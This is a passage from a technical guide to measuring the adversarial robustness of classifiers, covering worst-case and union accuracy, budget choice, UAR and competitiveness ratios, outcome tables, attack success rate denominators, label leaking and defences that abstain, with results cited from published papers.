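| Mean over attacks | 73% | 60% | A |
| Strongest single attack | 40% | 60% | B |
| Per-example worst case | 40% | 0% | A |
| Pooled test set | 50% | 60% | B |

Defence A is weak against cropping but nearly immune to the other attacks. No single attack is especially effective against defence B, but for every input, at least one attack succeeds.

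### Matching the rule to the attacker

The per-example worst case represents an attacker who can try every attack on an input and keep whichever works. An attacker with a copy of the model can do this in private, and one without a copy can do it by submitting files repeatedly and seeing whether the system accepts them. The score for the strongest single attack represents an attacker who must use one method for all inputs but knows which method works best on average. Such attackers are probably rare, and this score is common mainly because readers can take it straight from a table of results by attack.

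The mean and the pooled score suit a known mix of threats. If a company's records show that 80% of altered images are crops, a weighted mean predicts how often its classifier will be right on altered images, provided the mix stays the same. An unweighted mean treats all the attacks as equally common, usually without evidence that they are. Adding weak attacks can also raise it, though they can't raise a worst-case score. If one attack leaves accuracy at 20%, adding three that each leave it at 80% raises the mean to 65% for the same model.

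When attacks share a norm and a budget, their results should be combined by taking the worst case. Each attack gives an upper bound on the same robust accuracy, and averaging a tight bound with a looser one only loosens it. The choice between a mean and a worst case arises only when the attacks make different kinds of change, such as noise and rotation.

### Tramèr and Boneh's tests with three norms

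Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, combined their results in this way. They trained several networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and attacked 1,000 test images with budgets of 0.3 for L∞, 10 for L1 and 2 for L2. Within each norm, they took the per-example worst case over several attacks. They then calculated both the worst case and the mean across the three norms. All figures are percentages:

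| Training | Clean | L∞ | L1 | L2 | Worst case | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99.4 | 0.0 | 12.4 | 8.5 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| Against L∞ | 99.1 | 91.1 | 12.1 | 11.3 | 6.8 | 38.2 |
| Against L1 | 98.9 | 0.0 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 0.0 | 43.0 |
| Against L2 | 98.5 | 0.4 | 68.0 | 71.8 | 0.4 | 46.7 |
| Against all three | 97.3 | 76.7 | 53.9 | 58.3 | 49.9 | 63.0 |
| Against the worst of the three | 97.2 | 71.7 | 62.6 | 56.0 | 52.4 | 63.4 |

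The undefended network gets a mean of 7.0%, even though the L∞ attack alone fools it on every image. Among the three networks trained against a single norm, L2 training ranks first and L∞ training last by the mean, but L∞ training ranks first by the worst case. None of the three would be much use against an attacker who can choose the norm.

The network trained against L∞ also shows how a weak attack can distort a combined score. It seemed fairly robust to gradient attacks in the other two norms, with an accuracy of 66.9% for L1 and 78.1% for L2, but label-only attacks cut its accuracy to 15.0% and 14.0%. With one gradient attack per norm, its mean accuracy over the three norms would have been 78.7%, higher than the 73.2% of the network trained against the worst of the three. With all the attacks included, its mean is 38.2% and the other network's is 63.4%.

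Tramèr and Boneh traced the false robustness to the network's first layer, which had learned to respond strongly only to pixels brighter than about 0.3. Most pixels in a digit image are black background, with a value of 0, so an L∞ attack with a budget of 0.3 can't raise them above the threshold. L1 and L2 attacks can, because they may use the whole budget on a few pixels. But the gradient through the threshold is zero until a pixel has crossed it, so gradient attacks can't identify which pixels to brighten. This is a case of gradient masking. The two networks trained against all three norms learned the same thresholding.

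Training against several norms clearly helped, but the result still fell well short of separate networks, which scored 91.1%, 78.5% and 71.8% when each was tested against the norm it had trained on. If one network could match all three scores and its failures overlapped completely, its worst-case score would be 71.8%, compared with the 52.4% that Tramèr and Boneh reached.

They proved that some such loss of accuracy is unavoidable in a simple artificial task with two labels. Each input has one feature that usually matches the label and many others that are each weakly correlated with it. A small L1 change can flip the strong feature, and a small L∞ change can shift all the weak ones. For any classifier, the accuracies under these two changes add up to at most 100%, so their mean can't beat guessing. Real images needn't behave like this, and on CIFAR-10 the loss was much smaller. With changes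 limited to 4/255 in L∞ and 2000/255 in L1, the best network had a worst-case accuracy of 61.1%. This was about five points below the 66.2% that would be possible if the successes of the best separate networks overlapped perfectly.

An attacker who mixes attack types within one image can do more damage than the worst case over a list of separate types. Tramèr and Boneh built attacks that split the budget between L∞ noise and rotating and shifting the image, and tested them on networks trained against both kinds of change. On MNIST, the mixed attack cut accuracy from 83.8%, the worst case over the separate types, to 62.6%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. Mixing L∞ and L1 noise made less difference, cutting accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. They had predicted this from theory. If the model behaves almost linearly around an image, mixing two norms doesn't help the attacker, but mixing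 noise with rotation can.

### Union accuracy

When the attacks cover several norms, researchers usually use the term "union accuracy" for the share of examples a model classifies correctly under every attack, because the attacker may use any change that fits within at least one of the budgets. It has been the main score for defences against several norms since about 2020. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a network on attacks that try an L∞, an L2 and an L1 move at every step and keep the one that raises the loss most. The network's union accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 47.0%, compared with 40.6% for simpler ways of combining the three attacks.

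That advantage didn't last. *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) compares the main training methods on a smaller network, measured with AutoAttack and averaged over five training runs. The method by Maini and colleagues scored 43.9%, training on the worst of three separate attacks scored 44.0%, and Jiang and Singh's method, which pushes the model's predictions under two kinds of attack to agree, scored 44.6%. Scores varied by 0.6 to 0.8 points between runs, so these three results are practically the same. Larger networks with extra training data reached up to 53.3%. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs with 1,000 labels, the best result was 29.1%.

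Many papers give accuracy for each norm but not for the union, though a reader can still work out its limits. Union accuracy can't exceed the lowest of the separate accuracies. It also can't be lower than the clean accuracy minus the sum of the losses under each norm, because the attacks together can't break more images than that sum. Jiang and Singh report one network with a clean accuracy of 89.6% and robust accuracies of 54.4% for L∞, 76.7% for L2 and 58.0% for L1. The losses are 35.2, 12.9 and 31.6 points, so union accuracy must lie between 9.9% and 54.4%. The measured value was 51.6%, close to the upper limit, because the attacks mostly broke the same images. Tramèr and Boneh noticed the same overlap in their networks.

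Attacks that are less alike fool fewer of the same images. Jiang and Singh also tested CIFAR-10 networks on six kinds of change that were absent from training: altering a few pixels, fog, snow, striped noise, elastic warping, and changes to the image's JPEG encoding. A network trained against L1 attacks had a slightly higher mean accuracy than one trained against L∞ attacks (46.9% versus 46.2%) but a lower union accuracy (12.8% versus 19.1%). A third network, designed to cope with natural image damage such as blur, had a mean accuracy of 42.7% but a union accuracy of zero, because the JPEG attack fooled it on every image.

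Researchers also use union accuracy for attack types that appear one after another. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) briefly retrains an existing model whenever a new type appears. Adding a penalty based on adversarial examples generally raised union accuracy over the old and new types, by about eight points for one pair of attacks. A penalty based on random noise often lowered it.

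### Making budgets comparable

An L∞ budget of 8/255 and an L1 budget of 12 are in different units, and nothing in the mathematics makes them equally severe. Most CIFAR-10 papers pair the usual L∞ budget of 8/255 with 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1 because earlier papers did. ImageNet has no firm convention. Jiang and Singh allow an L1 norm of 255, while Scionis and colleagues allow 40.

The choice affects union accuracy a great deal. Jiang and Singh compared three training methods at several sets of budgets and retrained the networks for each set. E-AT trains on L1 and L∞ attacks only, and MAX trains on the worst of all three norms. These are the union accuracies in per cent:

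| L∞ budget | L2 budget | L1 budget | E-AT | MAX | RAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.5 | 12 | 55.4 | 56.4 | 59.1 |
| 8/255 | 0.5 | 12 | 42.4 | 44.0 | 44.6 |
| 8/255 | 1.5 | 12 | 25.5 | 35.6 | 37.1 |

E-AT is only one or two points behind MAX in the first two rows but ten points behind in the third. E-AT does not train its networks on L2 attacks, which hardly matters while the L2 budget is small. Someone who wanted E-AT to look good could choose the budgets in the first or second row and still say the test covers three norms. *S2O* (2026), which adds a further term to RAMP's training, reports 59.9% for the first set of budgets and 37.5% for the third. Its gains over RAMP are 0.8 and 0.4 points, much smaller than the 22.4-point difference between the two sets of budgets.

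In the first row, the L∞ attacks don't add a separate threat. Changing all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 gives an L2 norm of 0.43, so the L2 budget of 0.5 already permits every change that the L∞ budget permits. A tester can check in advance whether one region lies wholly inside another. If it does, the smaller region can't affect the true union accuracy, but it still raises the mean accuracy because it counts as a full attack.

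Changing the attack budgets can also reverse a ranking. In Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 tests, the network trained against L∞ had an accuracy of 71.0% for L∞ and 16.4% for L1, so its union accuracy was 16.4%. The network trained against L1 had a union accuracy of 53.1%. If the L1 budget were zero and the L∞ budget stayed the same, the L1 attacks would be harmless and union accuracy would equal L∞ accuracy, which is 71.0% for the first network and 53.4% for the second. The ranking must therefore switch at some L1 budget between zero and the one Tramèr and Boneh chose, so a tester who picks budgets after seeing the results can choose which network ranks higher.

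Even within one norm, a budget does not determine how an attack distributes its changes across an image. *How Much Do L1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) compared successful attacks of about equal L1 size on a CIFAR-10 network. The largest change to any one value was typically 0.31 when the attack could concentrate its changes and 0.06 when individual changes were capped. The capped attack also changed more of the image. Two tests that both report L1 attacks of the same size may therefore expose a model to quite different images.

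One remedy is to avoid choosing a single budget. Scionis and colleagues found that rankings under AutoAttack depend heavily on it. When they varied the L2 budget, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places. They propose measuring the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget. Their defence optimality index is the area under a model's curve divided by the area under an ideal curve, which takes for each image the most robust of all the models in the comparison:

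defence optimality index = area under the model's curve ÷ area under the ideal curve

A score of 1 means the model matches the best model on every image. The index has drawbacks. It changes when someone adds a better model to the comparison, and it counts results at budgets beyond any limit the threat model sets. It also treats each norm separately, so it doesn't show how to weigh L1 against L∞.

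### Using trained models as a yardstick

Budgets for changes such as fog or warping are harder still to compare with a norm. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, proposed measuring an attack's severity by how well a model can do when its training targets that very attack. They call this the adversarial training accuracy, ATA(A, ε), for attack A at size ε. It is the best accuracy among reference networks that trained against attack A at various sizes. A defence's score against one attack is its Unforeseen Adversarial Robustness:

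UAR(A) = 100 × Σₖ Acc(A, εₖ) ÷ Σₖ ATA(A, εₖ)

Acc is the defence's accuracy, and the sums run over six attack sizes. If a defence's accuracies add up to 180 points and those of the reference networks add up to 360, its UAR is 50. A score near 100 means the defence does about as well as training specifically for that attack.

Kang and colleagues use the same reference accuracies to choose the six sizes. The smallest candidate size barely lowers the accuracy of a network trained against the attack. The largest reduces such a network's accuracy below 25% or produces images that confuse people. They double the size repeatedly between these limits, then select the six sizes whose reference accuracies come closest to those for the L∞ attack. This is meant to keep an attack from seeming weak or strong just because of the sizes tested. For example, one network trained against L2 seemed to resist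 elastic warping well at small sizes but not at large ones.

The overall score, mUAR, is the mean of the UARs for L1 noise, elastic warping, JPEG changes, fog, snow and striped noise. Developers must not train the defence on any of these six attacks. On 100 ImageNet classes, an undefended network had an mUAR of 14.0. For networks trained against L∞, increasing the training budget from 4 to 32 brightness steps raised UAR for L∞, the attack usually tested, from 72.1 to 88.1 but cut mUAR from 42.3 to 31.8. The best L2-trained network had an mUAR of 50.7.

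The reference accuracy can also make UAR misleading. If adversarial training works poorly against an attack, the reference accuracy is low, and even a poor defence gets a decent score. A defence with 10% accuracy against a reference of 20% gets the same UAR as one with 40% against 80%. Because mUAR is a mean, good results on fog can also offset total failure on snow.

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, used a similar yardstick for a public leaderboard of 16 CIFAR-10 defences. They ran nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, including noise in three norms, colour shifts, small movements of pixels and warping. Their competitiveness ratio compares a defence's accuracy on each of these 180 attacks, acc(P), with the accuracy of a small reference network that trained against that attack, acc*(P). It comes in two versions:

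average competitiveness ratio = 100 × mean over P of acc(P) ÷ acc*(P)

worst competitiveness ratio = 100 × minimum over P of acc(P) ÷ acc*(P)

UAR divides the defence's total accuracy across attacks by the reference's total, while the average competitiveness ratio divides the accuracies for each attack and then averages the results. Suppose a defence reaches 40% accuracy on one attack, where the reference reaches 80%, and 20% on a harder attack, where the reference also reaches 20%. UAR would be 60, but the average competitiveness ratio would be 75 because it gives both attacks equal weight.

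The highest average on the leaderboard was 67.76 and the highest worst score was 3.30. A ratio of 3.30 means an accuracy below 3.3%, while random guessing among ten labels would give 10%. The top three defences by worst score ranked only fourth to sixth by average. In a separate experiment, longer training raised the average but lowered the worst score. The worst score applies the strongest-single-attack rule to ratios and doesn't account for different attacks breaking different images. A per-example worst case over all 180 attacks would be equal or lower.

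Dai and colleagues also wanted to penalise a defence whose accuracy collapses when an attack differs slightly from those in its training. Their stability constant is:

stability constant = maximum of |acc(P₁) − acc(P₂)| ÷ |s(P₁) − s(P₂)|

One ratio compares a defence's accuracy under an attack from its training with its accuracy under any attack in the test. It is the change in accuracy divided by the difference in the attacks' difficulty, and lower is better. An attack's difficulty is the error rate of a reference network trained against it. Only pairs of attacks whose difficulties differ by at most three percentage points count. If accuracy falls from 60% to 40% between two attacks whose difficulties differ by two points, the ratio is 10.

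The stability constant is hard to interpret in practice. The defence with the best average competitiveness ratio has a stability constant of 1,901. Two accuracies can differ by at most 100 points, so the two attacks that produced this value must differ in difficulty by less than 0.06 points, or about five images in a test set of 10,000. A difference that small could easily be due to chance in training the reference networks, even though Dai and colleagues averaged three runs. A low value isn't necessarily good, because a model that does equally badly on every attack has a stability constant of zero.

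### Mixtures of clean and attacked inputs

Most systems receive mainly unaltered inputs. Dai and colleagues define the expected error for a known mix of attacks, and treating "no attack" as one of the attacks extends this to clean inputs. If attackers alter a share π of the inputs, then:

expected accuracy = (1 − π) × clean accuracy + π × robust accuracy

This is the weighted mean again, so a pooled test set that leaves some inputs unaltered estimates it. The formula shows how common attacks must be for a defence to repay its cost in clean accuracy. Jiang and Singh tested two versions of the same ImageNet network, one with E-AT and one with RAMP. Using union accuracy as the robust accuracy, their figures give:

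| Share of inputs attacked | E-AT | RAMP |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.4% | 66.0% |
| 10% | 63.9% | 62.3% |
| 30% | 54.9% | 54.9% |
| 50% | 45.9% | 47.6% |
| 100% | 23.4% | 29.1% |

The two have equal overall accuracy when attackers alter about 30% of the inputs. If a defence lowers clean accuracy by c points and raises robust accuracy by g points, overall accuracy is unchanged when attackers alter a fraction π = c ÷ (c + g) of the inputs. Tramèr and Boneh's best CIFAR-10 network against L∞ and L1 attacks had clean accuracy 4.5 points lower than the undefended network and robust accuracy 61.1 points higher, so its overall accuracy is higher once attackers alter more than about 7% of the inputs.

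Reporting accuracy at several attack rates is more useful than choosing one, because the rate depends on where the defence is used. Accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of clean and attacked images reflects an attack rate of 50%. At that rate, RAMP would be the better choice here, but E-AT would be right more often in a service where one image in ten is attacked. The rate may also change once the system is in use, since attackers have more reason to try if attacks succeed.

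The formula assumes that the attacked inputs are a random sample of all inputs and that all mistakes are equally serious. Neither assumption holds in malware detection. Attackers have reason to alter only malicious programs, so the relevant figures are the accuracy on malicious programs under attack and the accuracy on unaltered harmless programs. Averaging robust accuracy over both labels gives neither figure.

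## Sorting one model's results by true label, clean prediction and adversarial prediction

For every test input, the tester records the true label, the clean prediction (the model's answer for the unaltered input) and the adversarial prediction (its answer for the altered input). With these records, the tester can measure accuracy on malicious programs alone and see what an attack did to inputs the model already got wrong, which a single score can't show. An outcome table counts the inputs with each combination of the three values. A tester with several attacks can make one table for each, plus one for the per-example worst case.

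With ten labels, the full table has 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 cells, and many of them will be nearly empty. Grouping the cells by which of the three labels match reduces them to five patterns.

### The five patterns

For a photograph of a cat, the patterns could look like this:

| Count | Pattern | Clean prediction | Adversarial prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stays right | cat | cat |
| B | Right then wrong | cat | dog |
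| C | Wrong then right | dog | cat |
| D | Wrong and unchanged | dog | dog |
| E | Wrong in another way | dog | frog |

The five patterns cover every possible case. If the clean prediction is right, the adversarial prediction is either right or wrong. If the clean prediction is wrong, the adversarial prediction is the true label, the same wrong label or a different wrong label.

When a model's prediction is correct both before and after an attack, the attack has normally failed, but this doesn't always show that the model is robust. A malware detector that labels every program harmless will be right about every harmless program, attacked or not. The unchanged prediction can also be a mistake. If an attacker alters a handwritten 3 until people read it as an 8, a model that still answers 3 has missed a real change, even though its answer matches the original label.

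Most attackers want to turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. If a defence uses randomness, though, the prediction can also change between two runs on the same clean image. The tester should therefore run the clean images twice to count the changes that happen without an attack.

When a model gets the clean image wrong and the attacked image right, the attack appears to have helped. This result can also come from a faulty attack, or from someone who altered the test images to make a bad model look good.

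When the model makes the same wrong prediction for the clean and adversarial images, the attack made no difference. Sometimes a prediction marked wrong is actually correct, because the person who labelled the image made a mistake.

When an attack changes one wrong prediction to another, accuracy stays the same, but the consequences can change. A car that classifies a stop sign as a give-way sign will at least slow down, but it may not slow down if an attack changes the prediction to a speed-limit sign.

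Researchers disagree about which patterns involve an adversarial example. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) gives three definitions. "Prediction change" requires only that the model's prediction changes, which covers B, C and E. "Corrupted instance" requires that the new prediction differs from the original true label, which covers B, D and E. "Error region" compares the new prediction with the true label of the altered input, so it differs from "corrupted instance" only if the attack changed the input's true label. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (Adam, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2018) accepts only B. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that these definitions nearly coincide when the model is very accurate and the changes are small. They diverge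 for many defended models, which often get 10% to 20% of clean CIFAR-10 images wrong.

### Two labels and eight cells

With only two labels, a prediction can't be wrong in another way, because there is just one wrong label. Four patterns remain, and keeping the two true labels apart gives eight cells. Here is an invented result for a malware detector:

| True label | Stays right | Right then wrong | Wrong then right | Wrong and unchanged |
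|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious (500) | 300 | 150 | 10 | 40 |
| Harmless (500) | 460 | 20 | 5 | 15 |

Across both labels, the attack makes 170 of the 930 correct predictions wrong, a success rate of 18%. On malicious programs alone, it does so for 150 of 450, or 33%. After the attack, 190 of the 500 malicious programs pass as harmless. An attacker who can also submit the original files gets 200 past the detector, because 10 more malicious programs pass only when unaltered.

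### From counts to rates

With N = A + B + C + D + E, the three accuracy and success measures already defined, plus the prediction-change rate, are:

clean accuracy = (A + B) ÷ N

robust accuracy = A ÷ N

attack success rate = B ÷ (A + B)

prediction-change rate = (B + C + E) ÷ N

The first three are linked, as Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues note: robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

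Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, report results for TRADES, an adversarially trained network from 2019. The network correctly classified 8,492 of the 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 test images. When they attacked those 8,492 images with PGD, it still classified 5,584 correctly and misclassified 2,908. Clean accuracy is therefore 84.92%, robust accuracy is 55.84%, and the attack success rate is 2,908 ÷ 8,492 = 34.2%.

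The model misclassified the other 1,508 images before any attack. Counting them as attack successes would raise the rate to 4,416 ÷ 10,000 = 44.2%, although the attack didn't cause about a third of those errors. The prediction-change rate could be from 29.1% to 44.2%, because the experiment didn't include the 1,508 images and some of their predictions might have changed under attack.

### How the denominator changes the verdict

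Papers measure attack success under several names and with different denominators. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on radar-image recognition, uses "fooling rate", "attack success rate" and "error rate" for the same quantity, B ÷ (A + B). Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) also use this definition in *SOUNDBREAK*. *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019) instead uses (B + D + E) ÷ N, as Cinà and colleagues do.

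For comparing attacks on one model, the choice matters little if the tester attacks only the inputs that the model gets right. The number of inputs that were wrong from the start is then the same for every attack, so both definitions rank the attacks in the same order. Between models, the ranking can change. The results that Wu and colleagues list for three adversarially trained networks under AutoAttack give the following percentages:

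| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary-guided | 88.70 | 53.57 | 39.6 |
| Self-adaptive | 83.48 | 53.35 | 36.1 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 53.09 | 37.5 |

The boundary-guided network has the highest clean and robust accuracy but also the highest attack success rate. The attack turns 3,513 of its correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 3,013 for the self-adaptive network. But the self-adaptive network gets 522 more images wrong without any attack, so it has fewer correct answers that the attack could change. The differences in robust accuracy are too small to matter much. It would be a mistake to prefer the self-adaptive network for its lower attack success rate.

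Attacks that transfer between models raise the same problem. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, made adversarial examples on one ImageNet network and tested them on another of the same design. With an iterated attack aimed at the least likely label, only 13% of the images that had fooled the first network also fooled the second. Yet the second network misclassified 32% of all the altered images. Networks of this type misclassify about 22% of unaltered ImageNet images, so the attack probably didn't cause most of the second network's errors.

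Averaging over classes also affects the reported rate, though this choice is easy to miss. *SAIPAS* calculates the rate for each class and then takes the mean. If an attack makes 9 of 90 correct answers wrong in one class and 9 of 10 in another, the mean of the two rates is 50%, although only 18% of all the correct answers became wrong.

### Lower clean accuracy can look like robustness

Adam and colleagues count only images that the model labelled correctly before the attack, because any errors the defence itself causes shouldn't count as successes for the attacker. This is sensible, but it overstates the robustness of a defence that mislabels fragile images even without an attack, because the denominator excludes those images.

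Suppose a further defence caused the TRADES network to mislabel 1,000 of its 2,908 fragile images before any attack, and changed nothing else. The attack success rate would fall from 34.2% to 1,908 ÷ 7,492 = 25.5%, even though robust accuracy would still be 55.84% and clean accuracy would have dropped by ten percentage points.

Something similar happened in one of Adam and colleagues' tests. Their defence inserts autoencoders, networks that compress and rebuild their input to remove noise, at several points in a small digit classifier. It reduced clean accuracy from 99.0% to 95.7% and the success rate of a one-step attack from 17.6% to 14.5%. Robust accuracy, which is clean accuracy multiplied by the share of correct answers that survived the attack, barely changed, from 81.6% without the defence to 81.8% with it. Against an iterated attack, robust accuracy rose from 56% to 70%. Against the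 strongest attack in the test, it was about 1% without the defence and 2% with it.

An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the same model's clean accuracy. Testers can avoid this problem by reporting A and B as plain counts, so that readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

### When an attack corrects mistakes

An attacker who may change an input by up to ε may also leave it unchanged. A worst-case rule therefore counts every input the model got wrong before the attack as wrong after it. This makes C zero by definition, and robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attack only the inputs that the model gets right, which saves computing time and gives the same robust accuracy.

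A fixed attack, by contrast, alters every input and keeps the result whatever the model answers. Hussain and colleagues, for example, add the same disturbance to the soundtrack of every video in a question-answering test. Such a disturbance can turn some wrong answers right by luck. Accuracy on the altered inputs is then (A + C) ÷ N, which can be higher than robust accuracy and even clean accuracy.

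For a fixed attack, C gives useful information about how firmly the model holds its wrong answers. Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2018), in *Facial Attributes*, examined networks that answer 40 yes-or-no questions about a face, such as whether the person wears lipstick. They took 1,000 training images, which gave 40,000 answers, and looked for a barely visible change that would reverse each one. Their main one-step method gave these counts:

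| Pattern | Answers |
|---|---|
| Stays right | 22,942 |
| Right then wrong | 13,268 |
| Wrong then right | 2,753 |
| Wrong and unchanged | 1,037 |

The method reversed 37% of the separate networks' right answers and 73% of their wrong ones. For a single network that answered all 40 questions, it reversed 44% and 95%. Many of the wrong answers were evidently close calls. The separate networks have a robust accuracy of 57.4% and an accuracy of 64.2% on the altered images. The difference comes entirely from wrong answers that the method made right.

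With two labels, any change to a wrong answer must correct it. Wu and colleagues found that most changes to wrong answers also corrected them in a test with ten labels. They took the 2,908 images that the TRADES network misclassified only after a PGD attack and altered them again to push the network away from its wrong answer. The answer changed on 2,889 of them, and on 1,928 it went back to the true label. The same treatment changed the answer on only 2,551 of the 5,584 images that the network still classified correctly after the first attack, so this network's wrong answers under attack were much less stable than its right ones.

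Someone could exploit this instability to hide a bad model. In *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2020) define a hypocritical example as a misclassified input that someone has altered so that the model classifies it correctly. A network they trained on CIFAR-10 images with mostly random labels scored 9.8% on clean test images, no better than guessing, but 100% after they altered those images by at most 8/255. An ordinary network went from 94.4% to 100%. Adversarial training reduced the risk but didn't remove it.

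A buyer who saw only the second score would think the useless network was perfect. The outcome table would put about 90% of the inputs under "wrong then right", but only if the tester had the original images. If someone tampered with the images before the tester received them, the table would not show it.

### Label leaking

Some attacks correct a model's mistakes because the altered image reveals the true label. Kurakin and colleagues found this effect, which they call label leaking, with the one-step gradient attack. The attack uses the true label to decide whether to brighten or darken each pixel, so a network trained on many such images can learn to infer the label from the pattern of changes.

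One ImageNet network trained this way was 76.6% accurate on clean images and 88.7% accurate on images attacked with the same method at a budget of 8 brightness steps. The gain of 12.1 points equals (C − B) ÷ N, so the attack must have corrected at least 12.1% of the 50,000 test images, which is more than half of those the network had got wrong. The accuracy of a comparison network, trained and tested with a one-step attack aimed at the least likely label, fell from 77.3% on clean images to 73.4% on attacked ones.

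Kurakin and colleagues treat higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones as a sign of a defective attack. But labels can leak even when accuracy falls. When they re-examined the adversarially trained digit classifier from Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 paper, they found label leaking on 79 of 10,000 test images. Nobody had noticed because the attack caused many more errors than that, so overall accuracy still fell.

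The effect disappeared with iterated attacks, probably because their changes are more varied and harder to recognise. It also disappeared with attacks that don't use the true label. Kurakin and colleagues suggest replacing the true label with the model's own prediction, but this helps less than it seems to, and an iterated attack is safer. When the model classifies an input correctly, the two labels are the same, so the attack produces exactly the same image and robust accuracy doesn't change. The attack differs only on misclassified inputs, which it pushes away from the wrong label, and this may correct the prediction.

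### Defences that can abstain

Some defences may refuse to label an input that looks suspicious or the model is unsure about. This makes "rejected" a possible answer both before and after the attack, which adds five patterns: right then rejected, wrong then rejected, rejected then right, rejected then wrong, and rejected both times.

Whether a rejection is a good outcome depends on the use. If a malware scanner quarantines an altered malicious file, the defence has worked. If a car's classifier rejects an altered stop sign, the car must still either brake or keep going. And an attacker who wants to block someone else's legitimate upload succeeds if the system rejects it.

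The rule for scoring rejections can greatly change a system's measured accuracy. Suppose a system under attack labels 50 of 100 inputs correctly, labels 20 wrongly and rejects 30. Its accuracy is 50% if rejections count as failures, 80% if they count as successes, and 71% if the tester leaves them out.

If only attacked inputs counted, a system could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. *Playing it Safe* (2019) makes this point and therefore counts every rejection of a clean input as an error, which gives this system 0% adversarial error but 100% natural error. *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images* similarly measures both the undetected rate, which is the share of attacks that fool the classifier and get past the detector, and the share of clean inputs that the detector wrongly flags. The share of altered inputs that a detector catches isn't enough by itself, because an attack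 that fails to change the label doesn't need to be caught.

Leaving rejected inputs out of the denominator can make a loss look like a gain. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) let an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model abstain on the 2% of test images whose labels were most uncertain. On the remaining images, clean accuracy rose from 89.7% to 90.3% and robust accuracy rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. But 60.4% of 98 images is 59.2, so the model gave slightly fewer robust answers per 100 test images than the 59.5 it gave without abstaining. It also gave about 1.2 fewer correct clean answers per 100 images, which means it had been labelling more than half of the rejected images correctly. Abstaining may still be worthwhile if errors do more harm than refusals, but the accuracy percentages alone don't show these losses.

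A model sometimes abstains mostly on inputs that it would have got wrong. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) describes a classifier that labels many noisy copies of an image and abstains when the vote is too close. With 100 copies of each ImageNet image, it labelled 65% of clean images correctly and 23% incorrectly, and abstained on 12%. With many more copies, it would have mislabelled most of the images it abstained on. With 10,000 copies it abstained on 4%, but each image took 15 seconds instead of 0.15.

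In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020) limit abuse by fixing the rejection rule before looking at any attack. They set the confidence threshold so that the system rejects at most 1% of the clean inputs it labels correctly. Even so, one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had an error rate under attack of 47.6% or 62.7%, depending on which inputs were counted. The lower figure covers only inputs that the network classified correctly before the attack, while the higher one also includes those it had misclassified. The higher figure leaves out any input that the system rejects however the attacker alters it, so a system that rejects more inputs is scored on fewer.

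## Comparing the standard and defended models input by input

An outcome table shows what an attack does to one model. To see what a defence changes, the tester joins the tables of the standard and defended models. Each test input then has one record with its true label and four predictions, a clean and an adversarial one from each model. With ten labels, there are 10⁵ = 100,000 possible records, so the tester again has to group them.

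For a fixed attack, each of the four predictions is right or wrong, which gives 2⁴ = 16 cells. The per-example worst case needs only nine, because an input that a model gets wrong from the start also counts as wrong under attack. Each model then leaves an input in one of three states:

- Robust: the model is right before the attack and under every attack.
- Fragile: the model is right before the attack, but at least one attack succeeds.
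- Wrong: the model is wrong even without an attack.

The seven cells that drop out hold inputs on which a fixed attack corrected a mistake by at least one of the models.

### The nine cells

The joined table below shows an invented test on 1,000 images. The rows give each image's state under the standard model, and the columns give its state under the defended model.

| Standard model | Defended: robust | Defended: fragile | Defended: wrong | Total |
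|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | still robust: 480 | newly vulnerable: 40 | broken outright: 10 | 530 |
| Fragile | repaired: 70 | still fragile: 200 | newly wrong without attack: 30 | 300 |
| Wrong | corrected and robust: 30 | corrected but fragile: 20 | still wrong: 120 | 170 |
| Total | 580 | 260 | 160 | 1,000 |

The totals give each model's results separately. With the defence, clean accuracy rises from 83% to 84% and robust accuracy from 53% to 58%, which looks like a modest success, but the defended model does worse than the standard model on 80 images. A test without an attacker would miss the 40 newly vulnerable images, because the defended model still labels them correctly when they are unaltered. The 30 newly wrong images are mislabelled even without an attack, so they affect ordinary users. On the 10 images that are broken outright, the standard model withstood every attack, but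 the defended model mislabels them even when they are unaltered.

Judging from the totals alone, the number of images that lose their robustness could be anything from 0 to 420. It can't be higher because the defended model fails, with or without an attack, on only 420 images. For a malware detector, the tester should also make one joined table for malicious programs and another for harmless ones.

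### Counting flips

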